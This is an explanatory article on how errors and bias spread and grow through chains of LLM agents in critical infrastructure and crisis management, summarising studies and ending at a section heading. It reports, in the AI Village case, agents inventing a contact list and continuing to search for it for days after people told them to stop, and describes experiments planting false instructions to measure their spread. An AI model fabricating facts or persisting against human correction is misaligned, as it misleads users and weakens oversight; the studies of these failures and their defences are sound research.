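# Bias amplification and unforeseen failure in AI agents used in critical infrastructure and crisis management

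## AI agents in infrastructure and emergencies

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model, usually a large language model (LLM), to plan a step towards a goal, carry it out through software tools, observe the result and repeat. Companies and governments are testing agents, and in some places already using them, in critical infrastructure and in managing crises such as floods, blackouts and cyberattacks. Critical infrastructure means services whose failure would seriously harm a population, such as power, water, transport, communications and healthcare. Two problems make agents hazardous in these settings. The first is bias amplification, in which a slight bias (a systematic error in one direction) grows between a process's input and output, or from one round to the next. The second is that an agent that passed its tests can still fail in circumstances nobody foresaw.

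Laws tend to define critical infrastructure broadly. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, list the 11 sectors in the European Union's 2022 directive on the subject: energy, transport, banking, finance, health, drinking water, wastewater, digital infrastructure, public administration, space and food. The list does not include emergency services as a separate sector, although an ambulance dispatcher depends on electricity, roads, phone networks and hospitals.

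### How an agent works

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, divides an agent into a model, a harness and a scaffold. The model plans. The harness is the program that turns the model's output into actions and feeds the outcomes back to the model. The scaffold is further software that gives the model access to particular tools and services, and often to a memory.

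Suppose a hospital's booking system slows down and an engineer asks an agent to fix it. The agent reads the server logs, and the model proposes that a full disk is the cause. The harness then runs a command that deletes old files and returns the server's response to the model. If the system is still slow, the model proposes something else, and the loop continues until the fault clears or a limit stops it. The agent keeps notes in memory between steps, so if it wrongly notes at step two that certain files are temporary, that error is still in memory at step nine.

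A plain chatbot has no such loop. It returns text, and a person decides what to do with it. A predictive model is narrower still. It answers one fixed question, such as how likely a patient is to develop sepsis tonight, with a number or a label. Older rule-based automation does act, as when a relay opens a circuit breaker because the current has passed a limit, but engineers wrote the rule and can read it beforehand. Reid and colleagues point out that rule-based systems, chess engines and self-driving cars also run in loops. The newer agents differ from these systems in being more general. Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, note that agents, unlike traditional automation, can create new sequences of actions and adjust their tactics while running. This makes them useful for problems that no rule covers, but it also means that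 testers have no complete list of possible actions to check.

Two or more agents that pass work or messages to one another form a multi-agent system. For Reid and colleagues, the link can be any channel through which one agent affects another, including a file system that both read and write, and the agents may be running copies of a single design.

### Random error, bias and unforeseen failure

An AI agent that sorts calls for an ambulance service could fail in three ways. It makes random errors if it occasionally mishears house numbers, too high as often as too low and equally often in every district. It is biased if it ranks calls from outlying villages below equally urgent calls from the city because the old records it relies on contain few village calls. An unforeseen failure could occur when a storm knocks out the phone masts in the worst-hit valley. The agent might then treat the lack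 of calls as a lack of need and send its ambulances elsewhere, even though each of its components works as its designers intended.

Unlike random errors, bias does not average out as cases accumulate. If an agent's estimates of arrival time scatter by ten minutes around the truth, the average error over 100 independent estimates will typically be about one minute (ten divided by the square root of 100). If the agent also estimates every village arrival four minutes too early, that four-minute error remains whether it handles 100 calls or 100,000. More data makes the bias easier to detect, but only if someone compares villages with cities.

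The bias in this example concerns a place. Bias can also concern a type of event, as when an agent ranks heatstroke below equally severe road accidents because its records contain few heatstroke cases. Bias concerning people, such as callers with a foreign accent, is usually called demographic bias. An audit that checks only for demographic bias would not detect that an agent neglects villages or heatstroke.

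Errors also differ in how they spread, and three terms keep the routes apart:

- Error propagation is the passing on of a wrong output that a later step accepts as correct. One agent records a patient's weight in pounds as kilograms, and a second agent calculates a dose from it.
- A cascading failure is a failure in one component that causes others to fail in turn. A power cut silences a phone exchange, and the dispatch centre loses its calls.
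- In a shared-cause failure, several components fail together because they have the same model, data, supplier or flaw. Ten substations run copies of one agent, and all ten misread the same clock change.

A check between two agents can catch a wrong weight, and a backup power supply can stop a cascade, but neither helps much when the checker has the same flaw as the agent it checks. Two independent checkers that each miss 5% of errors will both miss the same error in only 0.25% of cases, but two copies with identical blind spots will still miss 5%. Reid and colleagues regard this as one of the real differences from human organisations, because one flaw in a specification can recur in every running copy, which has no equivalent in a workforce of people who think independently.

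### What makes these settings different

Programmers have used agents for longer and more heavily than people in most other professions. Coding suits early use because software can check the output and mistakes surface quickly, as Reid and colleagues explain. Long-range planning has no ready test of whether a plan was the best one, and early errors compound in later steps. Much of the work in infrastructure and emergencies is closer to long-range planning than to coding.

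The systems are also tightly connected. Sharma and Pursiainen draw on the idea of "normal accidents" from safety research, which holds that in a system with many close dependencies, small internal disturbances can grow into an outage without any single large fault. They find that problems tend to escalate in electricity and information networks in particular, because nearly everything else depends on them. Balancing load on a power grid can require a response within milliseconds, which is too fast for a human decision, and even in slower tasks an agent may finish a series of actions before a supervisor has read the first alert. Some of those actions can't be undone, such as giving a patient a dose of medicine or sending an ambulance on an hour's drive to the wrong town.

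Crises are rare, so they are mostly missing from training data. Sharma and Pursiainen argue that AI systems can handle the kinds of variation found in past data but become unpredictable outside it. They may fail to act, fall back on brittle routines, repeat an earlier response or behave erratically. This argument mainly concerns robots and other AI with a physical body, and it draws on the crisis literature rather than experiments. It applies only partly to LLM agents, since a general-purpose model has at least been trained on descriptions of many disasters that a narrow controller has never encountered. Whether that training is enough needs to be tested.

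People also cannot opt out of agents used in infrastructure and emergency services. A shopper who dislikes a store's chatbot can shop elsewhere, but a household has only one water main, and a person who collapses in the street does not choose the dispatch software. People harmed by an agent's bias may never learn that an agent was involved.

None of this proves that people would do better without AI. Sharma and Pursiainen acknowledge that stress, overload and cognitive bias degrade human judgement in a crisis, and that attention narrows just when the situation is most complex. They conclude that people and AI should share the work, with limits on what the AI may do on its own.

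### Advice, approval and action

Those limits come in three levels. At the lowest, the agent recommends an action, which a person carries out or ignores. At the next, the agent prepares an action, and a named person must accept it before the agent proceeds. At the highest, the agent acts without approval, although someone may be watching and able to interrupt.

Sharma and Pursiainen use a finer scheme of four modes that maps easily onto this one. Their "human in the loop" is action after approval. Their "human on the loop", where a supervisor can override a running system, and their fully automated mode are both action without approval. The fourth mode, "human in command", describes who sets the goals and boundaries, and can apply at any of the three levels. In practice, the important distinction is between "in" and "on" the loop, because a required approval stops the action until somebody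 responds, while a supervisor who can override has to notice the problem in time.

An agent may have different levels of autonomy for different actions. Federal News Network's *Power in modern automation* (2026) gives an example from an interview with Chris Kraft, chief information officer of the US Secret Service. An agent that detects anomalies can take some lower-level actions automatically and recommend higher-level ones for a person to approve. Kraft was describing a pattern that agencies could scale up, and much of the evidence he had in mind came from prototypes.

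The safety of the lower levels depends on the people in them. Staff can come to accept whatever the machine recommends (automation bias), and approval takes staff time that an organisation may not have. An IT official at the US Department of Agriculture judged keeping a human in the loop untenable because of cuts, as Will (2026) reported in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*. Advice can also take effect without anyone deciding that it should. For example, if an agent writes a suggested priority into a patient's record and a second program sorts the queue by that field, the suggestion changes the patient's place in the queue.

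### How far deployment has gone

No reliable count exists of AI agents in use in critical infrastructure or crisis management, and official and scholarly sources disagree on how far the field has progressed. In May 2026, cyber agencies from five countries wrote in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* that agents "increasingly operate" across critical infrastructure and defence, but gave no numbers. Two months later, Al-Refai and colleagues surveyed the engineering literature on power systems, vehicles and robots, high-performance computing and communication networks, and described agents as "increasingly proposed" for such fields. Both may be right, since security agencies see deployments that journals don't report, and the engineering literature includes designs that were never put into use.

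The United States keeps a more detailed official record, but it covers AI in general. Federal agencies must list their uses of AI each year for the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) gives OMB's total for 2025 as 3,611 uses in 56 agencies, of which agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) also counts more than 3,600 uses, but in 41 agencies, and reports that nearly 60% of those with a known stage were at the pilot stage or earlier. The number of uses grew by 105% in a year by OMB's figures and by 69% by Brookings'. These rates differ because OMB's total for 2024 is 1,757 and Brookings' is roughly 2,100.

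Agencies classed 445 of the uses as high-impact, meaning that the AI output is the main basis for a decision or outcome. According to Brookings, more than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some of the required information about how the agency manages the risk. This missing information matters more for judging the systems than the uncertainty about the total.

The US federal AI inventory has gaps where agents in infrastructure would appear. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not report, and other agencies may report AI that manages cybersecurity controls as a single collective entry. The form has a field for the demographic variables a system uses, but none for places or types of event, or for whether a person must approve the system's actions. The inventory also lacks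 detail on ordinary office software. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (2026) records that 37 of 45 agencies named Microsoft Copilot in the 2025 file on commercial AI, and that the file had no questions about the data or oversight involved.

Surveys cover agents more directly but contain little about these sectors. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) surveyed 306 people who build agents, in 26 fields including healthcare. Of the 111 who gave a stage, 82% had worked on systems in production or pilot, but a sample of people who build agents can't show what share of hospitals use one. ExecutiveGov's *Is the Federal Workforce Ready for AI Agents?* (2026) reports a poll sponsored by the software company ServiceNow, in which 15% of US federal technology executives said they had already implemented agents and 53% said they were exploring or piloting them. *Agentic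 Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) cites a survey by another vendor, Dynatrace, which found that about half of agent projects in large enterprises were still at proof of concept or pilot and that people verified 69% of agents' decisions. If that is roughly right, about three in ten decisions go unverified, but the figure covers enterprises generally and comes from a vendor.

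ExecutiveGov describes agents across all three levels, though rarely with enough detail to place them exactly. At the Food and Drug Administration, agents help staff review products before and after they reach the market, which is mostly advice. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which provides healthcare to former service members, uses agents at its virtual contact centre to help collect patient information. Under a contract worth up to $1.6 billion, Salesforce plans for agents to route triage cases automatically. This will be action without approval unless a member of staff confirms each route. For the tax authority, a Salesforce executive promised that agents would not pay out funds or make final decisions.

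Multi-agent systems seem to be less common than the research on them suggests. Reid and colleagues consulted industry representatives in mid-2026 and found that deliberate coordination between agents was rare. Coding tools were an exception, since they start worker agents for parts of a task. Customer-service agents often passed queries to specialist agents, but typically included the whole original context, which leaves little room for misunderstanding. The representatives came from online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, so the finding may not hold for a grid operator or a military headquarters. Agents in one organisation can also interact by accident through a shared calendar, document or codebase, and a wrong entry can pass between them even if nobody designed a multi-agent system.

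Anyone deploying or evaluating such a system can begin by tracing how a single error travels through a chain of agents, then measure whether bias grows along the way and whether the agents' actions distort the data they receive later. They next need to learn how failures unfold in each sector, from cyber defence and power grids to hospitals and disaster response. They need this knowledge to decide sensibly which actions require approval, what to monitor, and how to stop an agent and find the cause of a failure.

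## How one error passes through a chain of agents

An analyst can trace an error by listing each step in the chain, what it accepts as true and what it checks. Because several steps can agree with each other and still be wrong, the analyst then looks for the first step that would compare a wrong output with something outside the system, such as a sensor reading, a test result or a report from someone on the spot.

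The pounds-for-kilograms mistake from the previous section is a small example. A patient weighs 154 pounds, or 70 kilograms. The dose is 5 milligrams per kilogram, and three agents handle the order before a nurse gives the drug.

| Step | Accepts as true | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| Intake agent records the weight | That "154" in the referral letter means kilograms | Nothing |
| Dosing agent calculates the dose | The recorded weight | That the field contains a number |
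| Pharmacy agent reviews the order | The recorded weight | The multiplication, and clashes with other drugs |
| Nurse gives the drug | The reviewed order | The patient's identity, and perhaps their size |

The patient needs 350 milligrams, but the order is for 770. The pharmacy agent repeats the multiplication and gets the same answer because it uses the same wrong weight. Nobody compares the order with the actual patient until it reaches the bedside, and the error is caught there only if the nurse notices that the dose would suit someone more than twice as heavy. Checking the patient's weight on a scale at the first step would have stopped the error much earlier.

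*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) identifies three places for such checks: the instructions each agent receives, the handoffs between agents, and the criteria for calling the joint work complete. The dosing chain had no useful check in any of them.

Reid and colleagues describe a real case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event when one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a contact list of 93 people. It asked another agent, Claude Sonnet, to look the list up. Claude Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name, and agents that later came across the file treated it as proof that the list existed. Counting the names in the file would have shown them that it was empty. They searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist.

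Tracing an error backwards from a failure is harder than tracing it forwards. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, reports that wrong runs often finish without an explicit error, and that LLMs judging the same runs may disagree about what went wrong. A failure can also have more than one defensible origin, which is why the benchmark in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) has several experts label each log. In the dosing case, one expert might blame the intake agent and another the designer who allowed a weight without a unit. Tracing forwards before deployment avoids much of this dispute because it only requires finding the first check that a wrong value would reach.

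### The arithmetic of a long chain

If each of ten steps is right 95% of the time and errors are independent, the whole chain is right about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). If later checks correct half of all errors, the effective error rate per step falls to 2.5%, and the chain is right about 78% of the time (0.975¹⁰). For the chain to be right 95% of the time, the checks would have to correct about 90% of errors.

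Independence here means that an error at one step makes an error at another neither more nor less likely. The calculation also assumes that any uncorrected error ruins the result. Neither assumption holds in real chains, because some cases are much harder than others and some errors are harmless. If one case in twenty is so confusing that every step gets it wrong, and the rest cause no trouble, each step is still 95% reliable and so is the whole chain. But all the failures occur in the confusing cases, which in this field could be the storm or the cyberattack. The assumption that checks correct half of all errors is the least realistic, because a checker confused by the same cases will correct few of the errors in them.

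Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, measured how often later agents corrected an earlier agent's wrong answer or replaced a right one with a wrong one. A planner proposed an answer, an executor solved the question with the planner's answer in view, and a critic reviewed the result. Barrak tested eight arrangements of three models (GPT-4o, a Claude Sonnet model and Gemini 2.5 Pro) on 673 multiple-choice questions with known answers, covering programming, logic and school exams.

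Barrak found that the planner's error rate was the strongest predictor of failure. It ranged from 0.8%, for Gemini on programming, to 40.5%, for GPT-4o on exam questions. The study's tables imply 901 wrong first answers in 5,384 runs and roughly 690 wrong final answers, so the later agents reduced the number of errors by a little under a quarter. If errors were removed at that rate in the ten-step chain, the chain would be right about 68% of the time instead of 78%.

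In the study, the net reduction in errors was about 10% on logic questions and about 40% on programming and exam questions. Only the logic result supports Reid and colleagues, who cite the study as evidence that later agents correct only a small fraction of earlier errors. The "planner" gave a complete answer rather than a plan, so the set-up resembles one person drafting and two reviewing. Later agents may have less chance to notice a mistake in longer chains in which each agent does a different part of the work.

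Barrak also compared two ways of passing work between agents. In the simple pipelines, each agent handed over the question and its current answer. In the "accountable" pipelines, agents used a fixed, validated format, and the system kept a record of each stage. The largest gain came with three copies of Claude on programming questions, where accuracy rose from 61.4% to 97.6%. Accuracy barely changed in many other arrangements and fell slightly in a few.

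Much of the largest gain seems to come from how the first agent was asked to work, not just from the handoff itself. In the accountable pipelines, Claude's first answer to a programming question was right 96% of the time, before any other agent had seen it, compared with 54% when Claude worked alone. These pipelines cost two to three times as much as a single model and took roughly eight to ten times as long.

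### Why adding agents may not help

An extra agent can make a good answer worse. Gemini alone scored 99.2% on Barrak's programming questions. When Claude and then GPT-4o followed it in a simple pipeline, accuracy fell to 71.7%, close to the 69.3% that GPT-4o scored alone. The last agent determined the final answer and often replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

A reviewer is useful only if it corrects more answers than it spoils. If 5% of the answers it receives are wrong and it corrects half of those, it corrects 2.5 answers in every 100. The other 95 were right, so it adds more errors than it removes once it spoils more than about 2.6% of them. Testing a reviewer only on wrong answers would not show how many right answers it spoils.

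Voting looks safer because no single agent has the final say. If three voters are each wrong 10% of the time, and wrong voters all choose the same wrong answer, the majority is wrong whenever two or three of them err. With independent errors, this happens 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8% of the time.

Now suppose that half of each voter's error is shared. In 5% of cases, all three are wrong together. In the remaining 95%, each errs independently with a probability of 5%, and the majority is wrong 0.7% of the time. The total is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.007, or about 5.7%, which is twice the figure for independent voters. Reliability engineers call this the beta-factor model, where beta is the share of a component's failures that affect all the components at once. With five voters, the independent group's error falls to 0.9%, but the group with shared errors is still wrong 5.1% of the time, and adding more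 voters cannot bring that below 5%.

Nobody has a good estimate of beta for agents in critical infrastructure. The closest evidence is Kim and colleagues' study of more than 350 LLMs, as reported by Reid and colleagues. When two of the models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. This figure differs from beta because it only covers cases where both models failed. Some agreement is also due to chance, since two random wrong answers to a four-option question would match a third of the time. Still, 60% is high for different models, and copies of one model with the same prompt will probably share more errors.

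Agents that see one another's answers become less independent. Reid and colleagues attribute this to conformity, because developers train LLMs to be agreeable and the models tend to move towards the apparent majority in a group. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which criticism among agents suppressed a correct minority view. In another case, a sequential pipeline settled on a confident probability although the later stages had never checked whether the earlier evidence had any substance. The extra agents added confidence but no information in both cases, though these individual cases do not show how often this happens.

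### How a false claim spreads

The voting model describes errors that agents share from the start. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, studied how agents come to share an error that began with one of them. Their model resembles those used for epidemics. For each agent i, it tracks the probability sᵢ(t) that the agent has adopted a particular false claim by round t:

sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ) sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β sⱼ(t))]

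The product runs over every agent j whose messages agent i reads. β is the chance that one such message passes the claim on, and δ is the chance that an agent drops the claim in a given round. This β is unrelated to the beta-factor model. If β is 0.37, an agent that reads messages from two others holding the claim will adopt it with probability 1 − 0.63², or about 60%.

While few agents hold the claim, the product is close to a simple sum, and the claim spreads if βρ(A) > δ. Here A is the table of who reads whom, and ρ(A), its spectral radius, measures how strongly the connections feed a signal back into the group. For five agents that all read one another, ρ(A) is 4. Xie and colleagues estimated β at 0.37 and δ at 0.025 for that layout, so βρ(A) is 1.48, far above δ. At first, the number of agents holding the claim would multiply by about 2.5 each round.

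In a one-way chain nothing feeds back, so ρ(A) is zero and the threshold formula gives no warning, although an error can still travel from the first agent to the last. Xie and colleagues call their risk indicator a heuristic and don't offer it as a guarantee for deployment.

They fitted the model to runs in which five agents exchanged messages for five rounds and one of them started with a random codeword. The predicted curves followed the observed ones closely. This supports the model only modestly, because the researchers could adjust two numbers for each layout and had only a few rounds to match. The runs also tested whether agents copy a codeword, which is easier than accepting a false claim and acting on it.

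The main experiment used a more realistic mistake, a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. Xie and colleagues planted it in the first agent's instructions in six widely used software frameworks, each running a team of three or four agents. In five of the six, every agent eventually adopted the notice. In LangChain, which passes work from one agent to the next, an average of 89.2% of agents adopted it. Some teams included a reviewer agent, but this did not reliably stop the spread.

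How far a claim spread depended on which agent it started with. In LangGraph and CrewAI, two frameworks where a coordinator directs several workers, a claim planted with the coordinator reached every agent. A claim planted with a worker reached 9.7% of agents in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI. Checking the coordinator's messages is therefore more useful than checking one worker's messages in the same way.

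Xie and colleagues also argue that errors get harder to reverse with time. On average, a correction at step two came after one contaminated round, and a correction at step six came after 3.9. This count would rise with time in any case, so it measures how much work needs redoing more than whether agents resist correction. The AI Village agents provide better evidence of resistance, because they kept searching after people had told them to stop.

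Agents follow their instructions by design, so the 100% figures measure how far an error travels once an agent has accepted it. They don't mean that every error spreads through a system. When the researchers inserted a bare false claim as an ordinary message instead, it seldom reached the final output, though in the worst setting it did in 46.7% of runs. Claims worded to look like routine, authoritative instructions reached the final output in most runs outside CrewAI, and another agent's accidental error may also look routine.

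### Why later agents accept it

Earlier work had sorted the ways in which such teams fail. For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected more than 1,600 records of runs in seven frameworks. Experts worked through 150 of them closely and agreed well on the labels (0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), after which an LLM labelled the rest. The result was 14 types of failure in three groups:

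- **System design**, as when an agent ignores the specification of its task.
- **Misalignment between agents**, which includes failing to ask for clarification, withholding information and ignoring another agent's input.
- **Task verification**, such as stopping too early or approving a wrong output.

Roughly a third of the failures occurred between agents. The models are now old, from the generation of GPT-4 and Claude 3. The labels classify failures by type but don't measure how far an error travelled. Cemri and colleagues expected that better models alone would not remove all the failures, since organisations of capable people also fail when they are badly structured.

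Verification remains a weak point in newer models. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same scheme to three of them and found that approving a wrong output was the type of failure that best separated failed runs from successful ones. With Gemini-3-Flash, it appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. With GPT-OSS-120B, it appeared in 94% of failed runs and 50% of successful ones.

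The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, calls the spread of errors between agents a cascading reliability failure and notes that the consequences often widen at each step. Reid and colleagues at the institute identify three risk factors.

The first is natural-language handoffs, because free text gives an agent many ways to express a wrong output that looks acceptable. In their example, a travel agent receives a written request that omits the departure airport, assumes the traveller is an executive at head office and books a business-class flight from the wrong city. A form with an empty airport field would have made it stop and ask. A form helps less when a field contains a plausible wrong value, as the weight field did in the dosing chain, though requiring a unit might have prevented that error too.

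They call the next factor model monoculture, meaning that several agents are built on one model and are therefore prone to fail from the same cause. They recommend using different models, especially where an LLM does the checking. Evidence from Kim and colleagues suggests that this reduces shared errors but does not eliminate them. In AI Village, agents from different companies still accepted the same invented list.

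The last is a task verification gap, in which each agent checks its own part but none compares the final output with what the user asked for. In the dosing chain, every calculation could be correct for the recorded weight without any agent checking whether 770 milligrams was right for this patient. Reid and colleagues recommend a separate check of the whole result, along with tests for implausible values at each handoff and saved states that operators can return to. They also suggest asking whether the job needs an agent at all, since a fixed sequence of LLM calls may be enough.

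These recommendations are based mostly on other people's experiments, including Barrak's. The institute's earlier report, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), adds that any agent needs retesting after a software update, because a new model version can change how the whole system behaves.

### When checking reduces error

The case for using several agents is stronger than the failures above suggest. Xie and colleagues accept that groups of agents filter out independent mistakes well, and they see the danger in agents repeatedly reusing one another's text. Barrak's results on exam questions show the benefit. The published repair and harm rates match only the exam results, and if they were calculated from those results, the later agents corrected 179 wrong answers and made 30 correct answers wrong.

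*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) builds on this idea and seeks reliability through redundancy and consensus instead of better individual agents. The voting arithmetic supports this design as long as the agents' errors are mostly independent. For votes, Reid and colleagues recommend having agents answer before they see each other's answers, which can protect some of that independence. For debate, they suggest adding an agent whose job is to dissent.

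The clearest evidence for verification comes from software that Xie and colleagues built as a defence. It sits between the agents and splits each message into single claims. It compares every claim with those it has already confirmed and records where each came from. It passes on claims that follow from confirmed ones and returns contradictions to the sender with the conflicting evidence.

How the software handles uncertain claims depends on its setting. On "Speed", it forwards them with a warning label. On "Balanced", it verifies those from influential agents such as coordinators, and on "Strict", it verifies them all. To verify a claim, the software consults a knowledge base and asks an LLM to judge the evidence.

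Xie and colleagues tested the defence in three of the frameworks, using both bare false claims, which mostly failed even without a defence, and claims disguised as routine or urgent instructions. Their results without a defence imply that about a third of runs in these frameworks would have ended free of the false claim. Having agents review their own messages before sending them made little difference, with 32% of runs ending free of the claim. Speed, Balanced and Strict averaged 89%, 93% and 94%, although Speed reached only 58.3% in its worst setting. Two existing guardrail methods also kept the claim out of most final outputs, but they interrupted the work so much that only 11% and 16% of runs produced a usable result.

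In a separate test, Xie and colleagues found that blocking was essential. Only 2.2% of runs stayed free of the error without any defence, and only 3.1% did when the system could detect errors but could not hold back or return a claim. An alarm that lets the message through while somebody reads the alert might do no better.

Verification takes time and depends on a reliable source. Strict took an average of 218 seconds per usable result, compared with 92 for self-review, and used more than four times as much text. That delay could be acceptable for drafting an evacuation plan but not for balancing a power grid. The researchers built the knowledge base themselves. In a real flood, the system would need a current record of which roads are passable. If that record came from the agents' own earlier reports, the check would only compare the agents' output with their earlier output.

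## How to measure whether agents amplify bias

The gap between two groups can widen along a chain of agents even if no agent is more biased than the one before. Suppose three agents in turn review valid applications for flood relief, and each passes on only the ones it approves. Each agent approves 95% of the applications it receives from group A and 90% of those from group B. After all three reviews, about 86% of group A's applications (0.95³) and 73% of group B's (0.90³) have been approved, so the gap has grown from 5 percentage points to about 13.

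This is accumulation, in which the same bias applies at every step. In amplification, an agent becomes more biased because of what it received from the agents before it. If the second agent reads the first one's doubts about group B and passes 85% of its applications, and the third reads both sets of doubts and passes 80%, 61% of group B gets through and the gap is almost 25 points.

Measuring bias only at the start and end of the chain doesn't show whether it accumulated or was amplified, and the remedies differ. The operator can reduce accumulation by removing a gate or correcting the bias at each one, but to reduce amplification they must change what the agents pass to one another. Accumulation also depends on the gates making separate mistakes. If all three were copies of one model that rejected the same applications, the gap would stay at 5 points. Shared errors make identical checkers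 unreliable, but here they would limit the damage.

### Seventy three-way choices

Li, Gao and Wang (2026), in *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm*, tested for amplification itself. This is difficult to do with yes-or-no questions because current models usually answer them fairly. For example, most models agree that a patient should have priority for a transplant, whoever the patient is. The researchers therefore turned 70 scenarios from Discrim-Eval, a set of test questions by the AI company Anthropic, into choices among three people of different age, gender and race. The scenarios include visas, kidney transplants, job offers and the suspension of an online account.

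Each agent reads the scenario, divides a probability of 1 among the three people and gives a reason. Later agents also read the reasoning of earlier ones. Li and colleagues describe the system as a graph in which the points are agents and the arrows show who reads whom. No arrow leads back to an earlier agent, so each answer can influence only the agents after it.

The researchers treat an even split, a third for each person, as the unbiased answer. They measure the distance from it with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income. Sort the k probabilities from smallest to largest and call the one in position l p₍ₗ₎. The paper prints this formula:

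G = Σₗ (2l − k − 1) p₍ₗ₎ / (k − 1)

With three options, the weights are −2, 0 and 2, so the sum is twice the difference between the largest and smallest probabilities.

In the paper's worked example, one agent answers (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and the next answers (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). The sum for the first answer is 2 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.8. The printed formula divides this by k − 1, which gives 0.4, but the paper reports 0.267, which comes from dividing by k. The second answer scores 0.6 with k − 1 and 0.4 with k. The second score is 1.5 times the first either way, so the discrepancy does not affect any finding about growth.

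The choice of divisor affects how to read the raw values. Those in the tables seem to have been divided by three, since most of the averages then correspond to answers in round tenths. On that scale the maximum is 0.67, and multiplying a value by 1.5 gives the average gap between the most and least favoured person.

Two ratios measure how much bias grows along a chain of agents. The layer-wise amplification factor is the average Gini at one layer divided by the average at the previous layer. The total amplification factor is the average at a layer divided by the first agent's average. A value above 1 for either ratio indicates amplification. In a chain of four identical DeepSeek-V3 agents, the averages were 0.133, 0.168, 0.175 and 0.186, which gives layer-wise factors of 1.26, 1.05 and 1.06 and a total factor of 1.39. This means the gap between the most and least favoured person rose from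 20 percentage points to 28.

### How much the preferences grew

Li and colleagues tested eight models, using only one model in each system. The table gives their results for four identical agents in a row, with total factors calculated from the averages. The last column shows the total factor for a "spindle". In this arrangement, a judge's answer goes to a doctor and an engineer, and a summariser combines their answers. A lawyer and a merchant then respond, and a second summariser concludes.

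| Model | Gini, first agent | Gini, fourth agent | Total factor, chain | Total factor, spindle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.270 | 0.384 | 1.42 | 1.33 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.133 | 0.186 | 1.39 | 1.93 |
| Gemini-1.5-pro | 0.149 | 0.119 | 0.80 | 1.50 |
| GLM-4v-flash | 0.151 | 0.194 | 1.29 | 1.87 |
| GPT-4o | 0.077 | 0.109 | 1.41 | 2.33 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.099 | 0.163 | 1.65 | 2.14 |
| Qwen-Max | 0.140 | 0.212 | 1.52 | 1.68 |
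| Step-1-flash | 0.070 | 0.085 | 1.22 | 2.06 |

In the simple chain, preferences grew stronger in seven models but weaker in Gemini-1.5-pro, which does not fit the paper's claim that amplification was consistent. In five of the seven, the largest increase came at the second agent. Preferences grew faster when agents saw all the earlier reasoning than when they saw only the previous agent's.

Giving the agents different professions (doctor, engineer, lawyer, merchant) did not stop the bias from growing, except again with Gemini-1.5-pro. Another chain had a judge, an analyst, a "reflector" that evaluated the others' reasoning, and a summariser. The reflector weakened the analyst's preference in six of the eight models, and in three of them its answers were more even than the judge's. The summariser then strengthened the preference in all eight. An operator who added a reviewer and tested only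 the reviewer's output would have seen the improvement but missed that the next agent partly or wholly undid it.

The researchers also tried a parallel layout and a fully connected one, each with a judge at the start, four professions in the middle and a summariser at the end. They write that the fully connected layout often amplified bias most, but in their tables the total factor was highest for the spindle in six of the eight models, perhaps because the spindle summarises twice. One row of the spindle results repeats two values from another model, apparently by mistake, but neither enters the factors above. *The Social Cost of Intelligence* (2025) offers some support for the general idea that more connected agents amplify bias more, since denser and more competitive communication generally increased bias in its tests on three benchmarks. It also reports that communication between agents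 could amplify stereotypes more than threefold.

Longer systems amplified bias more, though with diminishing effect. When Li and colleagues joined four fully connected groups end to end, GPT-4o's average rose from 0.067 to 0.133 in the first group, then only to 0.160 by the last.

The factor measures how much bias grew, so a system with a high factor can still end up less biased than one with a low factor. In the fully connected layout, GPT-4o-mini's average doubled from 0.086 to 0.171, while DeepSeek-R1's rose from 0.259 to 0.279, a factor of 1.08. DeepSeek-R1's final preferences were still much stronger. Anyone comparing systems needs the starting and final values as well as the factor.

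### One added sentence

Li and colleagues also tested how a chain responds to outside information. They asked four Gemini agents to choose among equally qualified visa applicants aged 40, 60 and 90. (The paper gives the version as 3.1 Pro in one place and 2.5 Pro in another.) The first answer was almost even, at 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. They then added a sentence they call neutral, "Innovative achievements are often accomplished by young people in society." With that sentence added, the first agent gave the youngest applicant 0.6 and the oldest 0.1. The second moved to 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the other two repeated that answer.

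Most of this change happened before any agent had read another's answer. The sentence widened the gap between the youngest and oldest from 0.1 to 0.5, and the chain then added another 0.1. The sentence is also hardly neutral in a choice between people of different ages, especially since the prompt told the agents to consider age. The agents mention both this instruction and the fact that real visa rules forbid such discrimination in their reasons. The example still shows that a document can introduce a bias that no agent had displayed before, which matters for agents that look things up in manuals and old reports. But it is one scenario, so it can't show how often this happens.

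### What the Gini coefficient leaves out

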